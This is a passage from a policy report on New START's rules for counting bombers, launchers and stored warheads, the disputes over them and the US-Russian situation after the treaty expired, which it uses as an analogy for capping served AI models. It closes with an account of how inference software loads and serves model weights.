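The escorts then told the team in writing how many nuclear weapons were on each deployed bomber at the base, which was normally zero. The team leader chose up to three bombers, and each inspector could spend up to 15 minutes looking at each one, including its weapons bay and the underwing pylons that can hold more weapons. The host could put soft covers over any nuclear weapons but could not remove the weapons. It could use the neutron test for any object on the aircraft that it declared non-nuclear.

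At an air base, inspectors could also enter buildings that might hold an undeclared bomber, but they could not insist on entering a bunker too small for one. The whole visit could last 30 hours, or up to 38 if both sides agreed.

The chief US negotiator described the inspection rules for bombers as fairly rigorous, according to Inside Defense. But if inspectors had found 16 nuclear weapons on a bomber that Russia had declared empty, they could have recorded a false declaration, and the bomber would still have counted as one warhead. Inspections were useful because they let each country check whether the other had started keeping its bombers loaded, since the counting rule was based on the assumption that neither did.

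### How a bomber left the count

Unloading a bomber did not change its count, so a country that wanted a lower total had to change the aircraft itself. It could destroy the bomber by cutting off a wing or the tail, or by cutting the body in two. The cut could not be at a joint where workers could bolt the parts back together, and the pieces had to stay in view of satellites for 60 days.

A country could also convert a bomber to carry only non-nuclear weapons. Technicians could alter either the weapons bay and pylon attachment points or the equipment that holds and releases the weapons. The country could also devise its own method, as long as the bomber could no longer use nuclear arms. The other country could ask for a demonstration but, as the Congressional Research Service notes, had no right to reject the method. That later mattered in a dispute over American B-52s.

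The first time a country converted a bomber of a given type, it had to show the other side the features that set it apart from a nuclear one. After each conversion, the aircraft had to stay on the ground for 30 days, available for inspection. Converted bombers could not share a base with nuclear bombers of the same type unless the parties agreed otherwise. At shared bases, inspectors could examine up to two converted bombers per visit to check that nobody had changed them back.

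The American B-1 shows why conversion was worthwhile. The United States had stopped using it for nuclear missions but had never converted it under START's procedures, so each B-1 still counted under START as a bomber and a warhead. Under New START, the United States agreed to show Russia how a converted B-1 differed from a nuclear one. Once it had converted all of them, B-1s would no longer count toward the limits. Russian inspectors could still visit the bases afterward and examine three B-1s at a time.

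### When a fixed number is useful

An attribution rule works well for something that is usually empty but can be loaded quickly. A count of actual loads would be accurate on the day of the inspection but could be badly wrong soon afterward. Assigning each object a fixed number keeps the total the same regardless of loading, and the other side can check it by counting large objects such as aircraft. However, the total doesn't measure how many weapons are loaded or how many could be.

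The rule also created an incentive to build bombers that could carry more weapons. Under New START, each extra warhead on a missile counted toward the 1,550 limit, but extra weapons on a bomber did not. If a cap on AI models counted each data center as a fixed number of copies, inspectors would not have to catch a model while it was loaded, but operators would have a similar incentive to fit more copies, or more capable models, into each data center.

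## Empty launchers and stored missiles: the limit of 800

Under START, an empty silo counted as holding a missile with its full listed number of warheads until its owner destroyed the silo. The United States had taken Peacekeeper missiles out of 50 silos by 2005 and Minuteman III missiles out of another 50 by 2008, but all 100 silos stayed in the count. It had also rebuilt four submarines to carry conventional cruise missiles. According to the Congressional Research Service, START still counted each submarine as carrying 24 Trident missiles with eight warheads apiece, which added 768 nonexistent warheads to the total.

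New START got rid of these phantom warheads by counting only what was loaded. But if an empty silo counted for nothing, a country could dig several hundred, store missiles nearby, and stay within both limits on deployed weapons until it loaded them. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the negotiators added the limit of 800 to restrict each country's ability to break out of the other two limits in this way.

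### How a cap on launchers restrains stored missiles

The limit of 800 also restricts the use of stored missiles, because a missile can't be fired without a launcher. A country with 700 loaded launchers, 100 empty ones and 1,000 spare missiles can load only 100 of the spares. To use more, it has to add silos or submarines, which take a long time to build and are hard to hide from satellites.

The force that the United States planned in 2014 fitted the limits exactly:

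| | Deployed | Non-deployed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III silos | 400 | 54 | 454 |
| Trident submarine tubes | 240 | 40 | 280 |
| Nuclear-equipped bombers | 60 | 6 | 66 |
| Total | 700 | 100 | 800 |

The United States could not have loaded all 100 non-deployed items quickly. Four were silos for test launches, and 40 were tubes on two submarines in overhaul. The most useful reserve was the other 50 silos, which the Air Force had emptied but kept. Several members of Congress had strongly supported keeping all 450 operational silos, even if some held no missiles.

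When the limits took effect in February 2018, the United States had 652 deployed missiles and bombers out of 800 launchers and bombers, and Russia had 527 out of 779. Russia therefore had more unused capacity, 252 compared with 148, but it was also much further below the limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. If both countries had filled every launcher and returned every bomber to service, Russia would have exceeded that limit by 79 and the United States by 100.

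The cap on launchers limited how many missiles each country could have ready to fire at once, but it did not stop either country from adding warheads to missiles already in silos. A cap on AI models could be backed by a similar limit on accelerators.

### How weapons entered the count, changed status and left it

A weapon could be subject to New START without counting toward any of its limits. The owner of a new missile had to report it once it left the factory, but the missile counted toward a limit only when it was in a deployed launcher. A finished silo counted toward the limit of 800 even if it never held a missile. A bomber equipped for nuclear weapons counted once its airframe left the assembly building.

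Russia keeps some of its missiles in canisters that serve as both shipping container and launch tube. Since an observer can't easily tell whether a closed canister is empty, the treaty counted it as holding a missile from the time it left the plant where it was loaded until the owner fired the missile or took it out to destroy it. American missiles travel in sections, so their first stage counted as the missile.

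When a crew lifts a missile with three warheads out of its silo for maintenance, the total of deployed missiles and bombers falls by one and the warhead total falls by three, but the total limited to 800 stays the same.

The owner had to send the notice within five days through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, the offices that the two governments used for such messages. It listed the missile's type and identifying number, the date of the change and the location. When the missile went back into a silo, the owner had to send another notice.

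These notices did not have to mention warheads, because each country updated its warhead totals only every six months, but they still helped in estimating those totals. The State Department's report on 2024 explained that when a missile goes into storage, its warheads no longer count as deployed. A submarine that enters long-term maintenance without its missiles can lower the deployed total by much more.

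The five-day rule gave no advance warning of a breakout. A country could load missiles into empty silos on Monday and legally wait until Saturday to report it. Its rival would have had to spot the work by satellite, and could later check what it had seen against the report.

Under a special arrangement, the database listed a submarine at its home base even while it was being overhauled in a shipyard, so inspectors had no right to visit the shipyard. Both governments accepted this because they could not protect sensitive equipment there during an inspection, and because satellites can generally keep track of submarines.

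A missile left the count permanently when its owner launched it, burned its first stage on a test stand, or destroyed it by an agreed method. In 2024 the United States removed six Minuteman III missiles: three by test launch, two by burning the first stage, and one by the treaty's elimination procedures.

Eliminating a silo took more work. The owner could dig it out to a depth of eight meters, destroy it with explosives to a depth of six, fill it with rubble and earth or gravel, or devise its own method. The silo then had to stay visible to satellites for 60 days. The US Air Force planned to fill its 100 long-empty silos with gravel.

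### Keeping track of stored missiles without capping them

New START did not limit the number of stored missiles. The earlier START treaty limited stored mobile ICBMs, which travel on trucks or trains and are therefore hard to find. Each side could keep no more than 250 of these missiles non-deployed, along with 110 non-deployed launchers for them. American officials had worried in the 1980s that the Soviet Union would hide spare missiles and use them to reload its mobile launchers during a war.

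By 2010 the United States worried much less about Russia's spare mobile missiles. The Congressional Research Service notes that the United States had spent 15 years counting Russia's mobile missiles as they entered and left the force. Russian production had also fallen from dozens of missiles a year to fewer than ten. Russia wanted the special restrictions on mobile missiles eased because only Russia had such missiles. The negotiators relied on the launcher cap to limit what a country could do with its spare missiles, and wrote other rules to track where the missiles were.

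Article IV of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* listed the kinds of places where a country could keep a non-deployed missile, including storage and repair facilities, submarine bases, test ranges and factories. A missile could also be in transit between these places, but for no more than 30 days. Without that limit, a country could have kept missiles elsewhere indefinitely by calling them "in transit".

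Every missile and bomber also had a unique identifier, usually its factory serial number. START had recorded identifiers only for mobile ICBMs. The New START database listed each missile's location by its identifier, and inspectors could read the number on the missile itself.

The identifiers made cheating with missiles riskier than cheating with warheads. An inspector who found a missile with an unlisted identifier, or a listed missile in the wrong place, had found a violation even without knowing how many missiles the country owned. Warheads had no identifiers, so an inspector could only count those on a missile and compare the total with the declared number.

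START had also let American inspectors permanently monitor Votkinsk, the Russian plant that assembled mobile ICBMs. A fence surrounded the plant, and any vehicle large enough to carry a missile had to leave through a single monitored gate. One inspector complained that months could pass without a missile to inspect.

New START dropped this arrangement. Instead, a country had to give at least 48 hours' notice before a solid-fueled missile left a factory, so that the other country could point a satellite at the exit. Liquid-fueled missiles required no advance notice.

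Each country could make eight Type Two inspections a year to check the declarations about non-deployed weapons. At sites such as storage depots, repair plants, missile-loading sites, test ranges and training sites, inspectors checked the number and types of missiles and launchers against the database. They could also measure a missile, and accepted it as the declared type if its dimensions were within three percent of those listed. Other Type Two inspections confirmed that a country had destroyed a missile or launcher, or that it was not secretly using a site it had removed from the list.

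The system's weakness was that Type Two inspectors could visit only sites that a country had declared at some point. If Russia had secretly built missiles and stored them in an undeclared warehouse, the inspectors would have had no right to look there. But hidden missiles would not have been much use without launchers, and Russia had little reason to build missiles in secret. Some estimates in 2010 suggested that it would struggle even to keep 700 missiles deployed, and in 2018 its missiles and bombers totaled only 527.

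The two countries also addressed reloading a launcher soon after it had fired. In the treaty's Fifth Agreed Statement, they declared that systems designed for "rapid reload" were unwarranted and that neither side should pursue them. They did not define the term but understood it much as START had, as reloading a silo in less than 12 hours or a mobile launcher in less than four. The new statement also covered submarine tubes. Both governments thought rapid reload unlikely, so they easily agreed on such broad wording.

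### Ford's objections

Christopher Ford, who had also criticized the bomber rule, thought these arrangements left a serious gap. In April 2010 he wrote on his website, the New Paradigms Forum, that each country could apparently own as many ICBMs as it wished if it kept them out of launchers, and that the warheads on those missiles would not count either. He imagined a Russian mobile launcher traveling with a reload vehicle and any number of armed spare missiles.

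Ford was right that the treaty set no limit on spare missiles. But the launcher cap limited how many missiles Russia could fire at once. If Russia had 200 mobile launchers and 600 spare missiles, it could fire 200 missiles in a first attack, and crews would then have to reload the launchers before firing the spares.

The treaty's location rules also prohibited trucks from carrying spare missiles around with a mobile launcher in peacetime, because the areas where mobile launchers operated were not on the list of places for stored missiles.

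In a nuclear war, neither side would have cared much about location rules, but the Congressional Research Service doubted that reloading would work then. Russian crews would have needed to take spare missiles and loading equipment into the field and use them while American weapons were landing around them, which Russia had never practiced. Ford had already argued that reloading a mobile launcher "wouldn't take very long", but his main evidence was that earlier agreements had treated it as possible. He accepted that secretly filling empty silos would be very difficult.

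His complaint about circular definitions matters less for the limit of 800 than for the other two. The 800 limit covered deployed and non-deployed launchers together, so a launcher would have counted once even if people disagreed about whether it was deployed.

The treaty left one kind of launcher out of both categories: fixed land-based launchers other than silos, such as the pads the United States used for space launches.

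The treaty defined a mobile launcher as one mounted on a "self-propelled" vehicle, and a railroad car needs a locomotive to move it. In his most alarming scenario, Ford suggested that Russia could therefore build unlimited numbers of rail launchers and load them within hours.

The usual answer, given by the Congressional Research Service, is that the limit of 800 applied to all ICBM launchers. The treaty defined an ICBM launcher as any device intended or used to hold, prepare and launch an ICBM, which would include one on a railroad car. Ford had anticipated this answer and argued that the treaty defined "deployed" and "non-deployed" only for mobile launchers, which implied that it did not cover a launcher that moved but was not self-propelled. His argument fails because the treaty defined both terms for ICBM launchers in general, in definitions that Ford himself quoted. It was also rather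 hypothetical, because Russia had closed its last base for rail-mobile missiles in 2007.

Ford said he hoped someone would show that he had misread the treaty. He was wrong about trains. He was right that the treaty left a gap on reloads, but the launcher cap and the location rules made that gap much smaller than he feared.

### The dispute over 101 launchers and bombers

A more lasting argument was about launchers the United States said it no longer had. Under START, a country removing submarine tubes from the count had to cut the whole missile section out of the submarine. New START let it disable individual tubes on a submarine that still carried nuclear missiles in the others. The United States used this rule to reduce each of its 14 Trident submarines from 24 tubes to 20. It also altered 41 B-52H bombers so they could no longer deliver nuclear weapons, according to The War Zone's *Russia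 Says Its Own New Weapons Are Exempt*.

In an unsigned letter to American lawmakers, described in *Russia Claims US Violating Treaty Over 'Unverified' B-52 Bombers, Missiles* (2019), Russian officials objected that they had been unable to verify the conversion of some B-52Hs and, since 2015, the Trident conversions. In 2021, Russia's foreign ministry claimed that the United States was over the limit by 101. The ministry reached this figure by adding 56 submarine tubes, 41 bombers and four silos, according to The Day's *Russia accuses U.S. of violating nuclear pact ahead of summit*.

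The numbers are consistent with American figures. Removing four tubes from each of 14 submarines eliminates 56, and the Congressional Research Service's tables show the same drop in Trident tubes, from 336 in 2010 to 280 in 2018. The tables show a drop of 30 B-52s, from 76 to 46, rather than 41. The other 11 were probably in long-term storage and missing from the 2010 estimate. The United States had declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers, so if it had wrongly left out even one, its true total would have been over the limit.

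The four silos are the weakest part of Russia's case, because a silo that can't launch a missile adds nothing to a country's ability to break out of the treaty's limits. In 2010 the US government told the Senate that it had four training silos at its three ICBM bases. START had counted them, but New START would not, because they were neither intended nor used to launch missiles. Russia complained that the United States had only renamed them.

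Russia's objection to the submarine tubes is harder to dismiss. The US Navy removed the gas generators, which push a missile out of its tube, and bolted the covers shut. It could undo both steps, so Russia argued that the tubes still belonged in the count.

The United States answered that New START did not require a conversion to be permanent. A converted tube only had to be incapable of launching a missile, and Russian inspectors could check the tubes for as long as the treaty lasted. The New Daily (2021) reported that the United States considered itself in full compliance and stood by its procedures.

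The Americans relied on the treaty's requirement that a conversion make the launcher or bomber incapable of using the weapons in question, while the Russians relied on its requirement that the other country be able to confirm the result. But neither country could reject a conversion method that the other had devised.

Russia had the better argument about the purpose of the limit, at least for the tubes. The negotiators capped launchers at 800 because a country can fill an empty launcher in a crisis, and a tube that the Navy can repair and refill poses a similar risk. Missiles in the 56 tubes could carry 448 warheads, using START's count of eight per missile. The American answer was reasonable while Russian inspectors could visit the submarines, but it became much weaker when inspections stopped in March 2020. The treaty has since expired and no longer prevents the Navy from reopening the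 tubes.

The United States could have ended the dispute over the tubes by counting them and giving up 56 other launchers or bombers. Fifty of those could have been its empty Minuteman silos, but it chose to keep them.

Russia agreed to extend the treaty in February 2021 despite its complaint, which it raised again that May. The treaty had a forum for such disputes, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which normally met twice a year. According to the State Department, Russia had refused to convene the commission since 2022, and in March 2023 it turned down an American request for an emergency session. The two governments never announced a settlement, so the 101 launchers and bombers were apparently still in dispute when the treaty expired.

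## Stored warheads: left uncounted, and the reserve that remained when the treaty expired

When a country removed a missile from its silo, New START required it to report the move but not what happened to the warheads. A warhead taken off a deployed missile no longer counted under the treaty, and the country could store it in working order indefinitely.

Suppose a country has 100 missiles with three warheads each. If technicians take two warheads off every missile, the country's count falls from 300 to 100, but it still owns the other 200 and can put them back. The United States has a reserve of this kind. Each of its 400 deployed ICBMs carries one warhead, although about half could carry three, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

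Both countries have large reserves. The Washington Times (2026) reported in June that the United States had about 1,700 deployed warheads and 1,930 in reserve. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* that Russia had 1,796 deployed strategic warheads, including those at bomber bases, and 810 in storage. Russia also has about 1,794 nonstrategic warheads for shorter-range weapons, which New START did not cover. These figures exclude more than 2,000 retired warheads that the two countries have yet to dismantle.

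### Why the treaty left them out

The United States wanted a reserve of stored warheads, which its 2010 review of nuclear policy called a hedge against technical faults and a much more dangerous world (Knox 2026, *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits?*). If engineers found a defect in one type of warhead, the military could replace it with another type from storage. A cap on stored warheads would have limited this hedge.

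A limit on stored warheads would also have been very hard to verify. Warheads are small enough that up to eight fit on one submarine missile, so an ordinary truck can move a warhead and an ordinary building can hold many. Inspectors know where to look for deployed warheads because satellites can find silos and submarines, but stored warheads don't have to be near anything so conspicuous.

Secrecy made stored warheads even harder to count. At a missile base, inspectors could count covered reentry vehicles without establishing what was inside, but in a storage bunker they would have had to work out which containers held warheads. Detailed radiation measurements could help, but they could also reveal a warhead's design.

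A country cheating on a cap on stored warheads would hide real ones at undeclared sites, so inspectors would need access to those sites. If the country had agreed to destroy warheads, it might hand over fakes and keep the real ones, so inspectors would need a way to tell them apart. Limiting stored warheads and then reducing them would require solving both problems.

Neither the United States nor Russia opened its warhead storage sites to the other under New START, not even the bunkers at bomber bases, which held only part of each country's reserve.

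### Attempts to include them

In Helsinki in March 1997, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed on the outline of a START III treaty that would cut each side to between 2,000 and 2,500 deployed strategic warheads. It would also include measures to make warhead stocks more transparent and to destroy warheads, so that neither country could quickly reverse the cuts.

However, the two presidents had agreed to begin negotiations only after START II, signed in 1993, entered into force, and it never did. Russia's parliament approved START II in 2000 with conditions related to missile defense, and the US Senate never took up the agreements that would have met them. In June 2002 the United States left the treaty that limited missile defenses, and Russia abandoned START II the next day.

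When Barack Obama signed New START, he said he hoped to discuss cuts in stored and tactical (nonstrategic) weapons next. The Senate also wanted talks on nonstrategic weapons. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators on New START, still regards limits on those warheads as the top US priority, as she said in *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026), a discussion with four specialists published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank.

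Those negotiations never began. Russia wanted to discuss other matters too, including missile defense. In 2023 its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, complained that the United States singled out the issues that interested it and ignored Russia's, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

The two reserves also differ in ways that make a partial limit hard to agree on. By Knox's figures, the United States has only 200 nonstrategic warheads, so a cap on those alone would mostly constrain Russia, while a cap on stored strategic warheads alone would mostly constrain the United States, which has more of them. Under a single cap on all warheads, each country could give up some of the type it has most of.

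The first Trump administration tried something like this in late 2020, a few months before New START was originally due to expire. It proposed a short extension if Russia accepted a freeze on warheads and new verification measures. The Federation of American Scientists says that Russia rejected the proposal, but Russia had moved toward it in October, when it offered to freeze its total number of warheads for a year as a political commitment, provided the United States added no other conditions. The Americans wanted to agree on what the freeze covered and how to check it. Without a declared starting total, neither country could have known whether the other was keeping its promise.

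### How quickly the reserve could return

Arms controllers call moving warheads from storage onto missiles or bombers "uploading". In her report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Knox estimated how many warheads each country could upload using only warheads and launchers it already had.

| | US now | US after upload | Russia now | Russia after upload | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
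| Bombers | 300 | 780 | 200 | 586 | Weeks |
| Submarine missiles | 970 | 1,920 | 640 | 992 | Months |
| ICBMs | 400 | 800 | 878 | 1,254 | Years |
| Total | 1,670 | 3,500 | 1,718 | 2,832 | |

The bomber figures include weapons stored at bomber bases. The United States would add 480 by trucking them there from an underground storage complex at Kirtland in New Mexico. The bomber rule allowed this even while the treaty was in force, so the treaty restrained only about 1,350 of the 1,830 weapons that Knox thinks the United States could add.

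The Federation of American Scientists estimates that crews could load the weapons already at the bases onto bombers in days or weeks. But bombers have not routinely carried nuclear weapons since 1992, and keeping them loaded again would increase the risk of accidents and terrorist attacks.

The submarine estimate assumes that every missile carries eight warheads instead of the current four or five. In 2022, 220 of the fleet's 280 tubes held missiles. Eight warheads on each would make 1,760, so reaching 1,920 would take 20 more missiles. Knox expects the whole job to take about six months, because submarines can only load warheads when they return to port.

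The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could in theory add 800 to 900 warheads to its submarines, but considers 400 to 500 more realistic because military planners want to keep the option of firing just one or two warheads at a target. A submarine crew could not do that if every missile carried eight. Using the lower estimate instead of Knox's reduces the American total from 3,500 to about 3,000.

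Of the three forces, ICBMs would take the longest to load. If about 200 of them can each take two more warheads, that accounts for the extra 400. The Air Force could also put missiles back in its 50 empty silos. The work would compete for crews and money with the program to replace the missiles, and Michael Elliott, who represented the US Joint Chiefs of Staff in the New START talks, expects the Pentagon to be wary of anything that interferes with that program.

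Supporters of a larger US force arrive at similar totals. Schneider (2026), in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, cites a study he co-wrote that found room for about 1,626 warheads on submarines and 1,000 on ICBMs, with several hundred more for bombers. He also cites a 2020 Congressional Budget Office estimate that uploading to 3,500 warheads would cost $100 million. That is very little for a military program, though the work would take several years.

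Estimates for Russia vary more. Kristensen and colleagues write that it could increase its deployed arsenal by up to 60 percent, but that figure comes from an analysis published in 2023. By their 2026 numbers, adding all 810 stored strategic warheads to the 1,796 deployed ones would increase the deployed arsenal by only 45 percent. They expect Russia to need hours or days to load its bombers, months for its submarines and several years for its ICBMs.

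In February 2026, Schneider wrote that Russia may have as many as 2,000 more strategic warheads than the Federation of American Scientists estimates. In March, US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, published an estimate of about 2,600 Russian strategic warheads, deployed and stored. That is almost exactly the total that Kristensen and colleagues at the Federation give, and about 2,000 below Schneider's upper figure.

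The United States therefore seems to have the larger reserve. Over a longer period Russia might catch up, since it is better equipped to make new warheads. Congress required the US government to be able to produce 80 plutonium cores a year by 2030, but Knox reports that officials have acknowledged it will miss that target. Gottemoeller told senators in February that Russia could pull ahead quickly if the United States started an upload race. Public estimates can't rule that out, because they give only rough times for each type of weapon.

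### Checking that a site holds no weapons

A country can make its reserve slower to use without revealing how large it is. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has studied how inspectors could confirm that a site holds no nuclear weapons. In 2023, it and several partners tested procedures for this at a former missile site in Switzerland.

A country would first declare that certain places, such as air bases, were free of nuclear weapons. Inspectors could arrive at short notice, search the bunkers, and hold radiation detectors against any container large enough for a warhead. The host would have fewer secrets to protect, because there should be no weapons there. If the inspectors found even one, they would have caught a violation without needing to know how many the country owned.

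New START's neutron test applied the same idea to a single object. Like that test, a search of a whole site would have difficulty detecting highly enriched uranium, although inspectors could open or X-ray containers more freely if the site held nothing secret.

Such checks would be most useful at bomber bases. If the United States moved all its bomber weapons to Kirtland, bringing them back would take weeks, while loading weapons already at the bases might take days. Russia could also watch for the convoys. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (2026), part of the Nuclear Notebook series by Kristensen and colleagues, reports that the United States will instead add nuclear storage at the Ellsworth, Dyess and Barksdale air bases.

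The method would not work at a missile base, where some warheads are supposed to be present. It also cannot show how many warheads remain at the sites a country keeps closed, and the country could bring weapons to an empty site after the inspectors left. It would slow the use of the reserve only if inspectors could return at short notice.

### After 5 February 2026

On 22 September 2025, Vladimir Putin offered to observe New START's central limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same. He did not offer to resume inspections. Donald Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but on 4 February 2026 Russia's foreign ministry said it had received no formal reply (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). The treaty expired the next day, and Trump wrote on social media that he wanted a new and better one instead. Kristensen and colleagues report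 that Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, later said in a statement that the United States had rejected the offer.

The two sides may have considered a shorter arrangement. Axios reported that during talks in Abu Dhabi, their representatives had discussed observing the limits informally for six months, and a Kremlin spokesman confirmed the discussions. Yeaw told an audience at the Hudson Institute on 17 February, "I know of no such agreement," according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026).

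American officials also began to speak openly about the reserve. On 6 February, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that the United States retained "non-deployed nuclear capacity" that it could use if the president ordered it. Five days later, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the old limits only as long as the United States did.

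It is unclear whether the United States has exceeded the treaty's limits. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported on 10 February that the Navy had begun putting more missiles on some submarines. The article called the missiles ICBMs, which submarines do not carry, and later accounts do not confirm the report.

The Navy also does not appear to have reopened the four tubes it had disabled on each submarine. Congress provided $62 million for this, but only for work after 1 March. That month, Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, still counted 20 tubes on each of the 14 submarines, according to Defense One's *More Columbia-class submarines?* (2026). Howard, a naval officer, gave the same count in *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries* (2026), in the October issue of the US Naval Institute's *Proceedings*.

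These counts do not show whether the Navy has uploaded warheads, because it could have loaded more missiles into tubes that were already open, or added warheads to missiles on submarines that had returned to port. The United States no longer has to tell Russia or anyone else about such changes.

Congress has also ordered the Pentagon to plan for putting more warheads on ICBMs. But when Correll and another senior Pentagon official previewed a review of nuclear forces in August, they said they wanted more tactical weapons, and neither directly addressed whether the deployed strategic force would grow (Liang, 2026, *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*).

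Russia appears to have stayed below the limits, but Kristensen and colleagues warn that outside estimates will become less reliable. Russia last released treaty data for September 2022, when it declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the maximum.

By August the United States and Russia still had no dialogue on replacing New START, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Trump wants China to join a new treaty. China has less reason to accept limits because it has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Chinese officials say the two larger powers should cut first.

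On 19 November in Shenzhen, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping discussed nuclear weapons as a group for the first time. They met for 80 minutes, issued a short declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. They set no limits and no date for negotiations. The three countries had signed a stronger statement with Britain and France in 2022, which included the goal of a world without nuclear weapons, and the five have held regular talks on nuclear matters since 2010.

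Trump said in Shenzhen that the three would explore possible reductions. By the next day he had cast doubt on whether the United States would make any, according to *Trump invokes Yalta talks as he outlines vision* (Abdalla, 2026).

In December, the Arms Control Association proposed that all five countries freeze the size of their nuclear forces and promise not to add warheads to existing missiles and bombers. This would address uploading directly, but it would be hard to check without inspections. Putin's offer covers only the year to February 2027, and he has said he will then consider whether to continue.

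### What the limit on deployed warheads was worth

Schneider gives the strongest reasons to think the limit meant little. The reserve survived, loading it would be cheap, and after March 2020 no inspectors were in Russia to check whether it had begun loading. He also quotes Christopher Bond, then vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, who said in 2010 that the United States could not reliably verify the 1,550 limit even with inspections.

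For bombers, the criticism is largely right. Both countries could move hundreds of weapons to their bases within weeks, and the treaty allowed it.

It is less convincing for missiles. The United States would need about six months to add 950 warheads to its submarines, and Russia could begin adding its own well before the Americans finished, so neither side could expect to gain a large lead by surprise. The limit gave each country a number to plan its forces around, and both designed their modernization programs to fit it.

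This argument depends on each country noticing when the other loads more warheads, which is only partly visible. Satellite images can show a crew opening a silo or a submarine returning to port, but both happen during ordinary maintenance, and the images can't show how many warheads are loaded. A few extra warheads could easily go unnoticed, though a large upload would probably stand out because crews would have to visit hundreds of silos or handle missiles from most of the submarine fleet. This is consistent with the State Department's conclusion that Russia might have slightly exceeded the limit in 2024, but not by a large amount.

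Inspections and data exchanges made those judgments more precise. Elliott expects that without them, the ranges in intelligence estimates will widen, which would lead commanders to ask for more weapons as a precaution. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official who also spoke to CFR, favors a modest upload of stored warheads because China's growing arsenal gives the United States more targets to cover. Jane Vaynman, formerly of the State Department, doubts that this would help, since Russia and China could add warheads too.

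If neither country has uploaded stored warheads on a large scale in the ten months since the treaty expired, cost and the strain on crews may have restrained them as much as the treaty did. But a large upload could take years, and both governments may still be deciding, so it is too early to tell.

The limit was therefore useful for missiles, mainly because warheads take a long time to load. Operators can load a stored AI model much faster.

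## How a stored AI model becomes a served one, and what could be counted

The United States would need about six months to fill its submarine missiles with warheads from storage, but an operator can put a stored AI model into service in minutes. A cap on served models would have to work despite that speed. It would also need a unit of counting, and the obvious units all give odd counts once a data center runs real workloads.

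### From a file to a working service

A stored model is a set of files called a checkpoint. It contains the model's weights and small files that describe the model's design and how it divides text into tokens, the words and pieces of words that it reads and writes. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has a trillion weights, also called parameters. Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, put the download at 958.52 gigabytes, or about one byte per parameter, so it fits on a single hard drive.

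To serve the model, an operator starts a program called an inference engine. The engine reads the weights into the server's ordinary memory, then copies them into the accelerators' much faster memory. No single accelerator can hold a terabyte, so the engine splits the weights, for example by giving each chip a slice of every layer. The chips then have to exchange partial results for every token, so operators keep each copy on chips joined by fast links.

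Each request also takes up memory. As the model reads and writes, it stores intermediate results for the text so far in a KV cache, so it doesn't have to calculate them again for every new token. The research group Epoch AI calculated in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) that for Kimi K2.6, a later version, a request with about 8,500 tokens of text needs roughly 280 megabytes. The memory left over after loading the weights limits how many requests a copy can handle at once.

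Serving is affordable because the chips handle many requests together. To produce a token, they have to read the weights from memory, and one reading can serve hundreds of users. Epoch AI modeled a rack of 72 NVIDIA accelerators holding one copy of Kimi K2.6, compressed to 500 gigabytes. By its simplified estimate, writing 1,000 tokens for each of B users takes about 869 + 0.5B milliseconds, as long as B is below about 870. Almost all of the 869 milliseconds is spent reading the weights a thousand times, and all the users share that time.

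With 100 users, the rack takes 919 milliseconds and produces about 109,000 tokens per second. With 870 users, it takes 1,304 milliseconds and produces about 667,000. Beyond 870 users, the chips' calculating speed becomes the limit, and extra users only slow everyone down. Epoch AI estimates about 400,000 tokens per second under real conditions. Even at that rate, one copy can do several times as much work with many users as with few.

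If a copy can't keep up with requests, the operator's software adds another. *DeepServe* (2025) describes five steps for doing this: reserving machines, starting an engine with no model in it, loading the weights, finishing the setup, and directing requests to the new copy. The system can complete the first two steps in advance and keep engines ready to load a model.

### How long loading takes

*Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) timed these stages for fairly small models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. On a server that had never run the model, the wait was 57 to 85 seconds. A model with 7 billion parameters took 74.3 seconds.

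| Stage | What the software does | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Process start | Launches the program that receives requests | 7.5 |
| Engine setup | Launches the program that controls the accelerator, and reads the model's design | 17.2 |
| Loading | Copies the weights from disk to the accelerator | 6.9 |
| Compilation | Translates the model into fast instructions for the chip | 24.4 |
| Memory test | Runs dummy text to find out how much memory is left for requests | 12.6 |
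| Recording | Records sequences of instructions for quick replay | about 6 |

Loading the weights took only 9 percent of the startup time. Most of the other work either gives the same result on every server or doesn't depend on the model. Kim and colleagues therefore had one server save its results for the others and kept partly started engines ready, which cut the startup time to between 11 and 21 seconds. They used only two servers and emulated the shared memory that their method needs, so it might not work as well in a large data center.

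Loading the weights takes up a larger share of startup time for bigger models. *Tangram* (2025) found that once engineers had sped up the other stages, loading dominated startup time and grew in proportion to the model's size.

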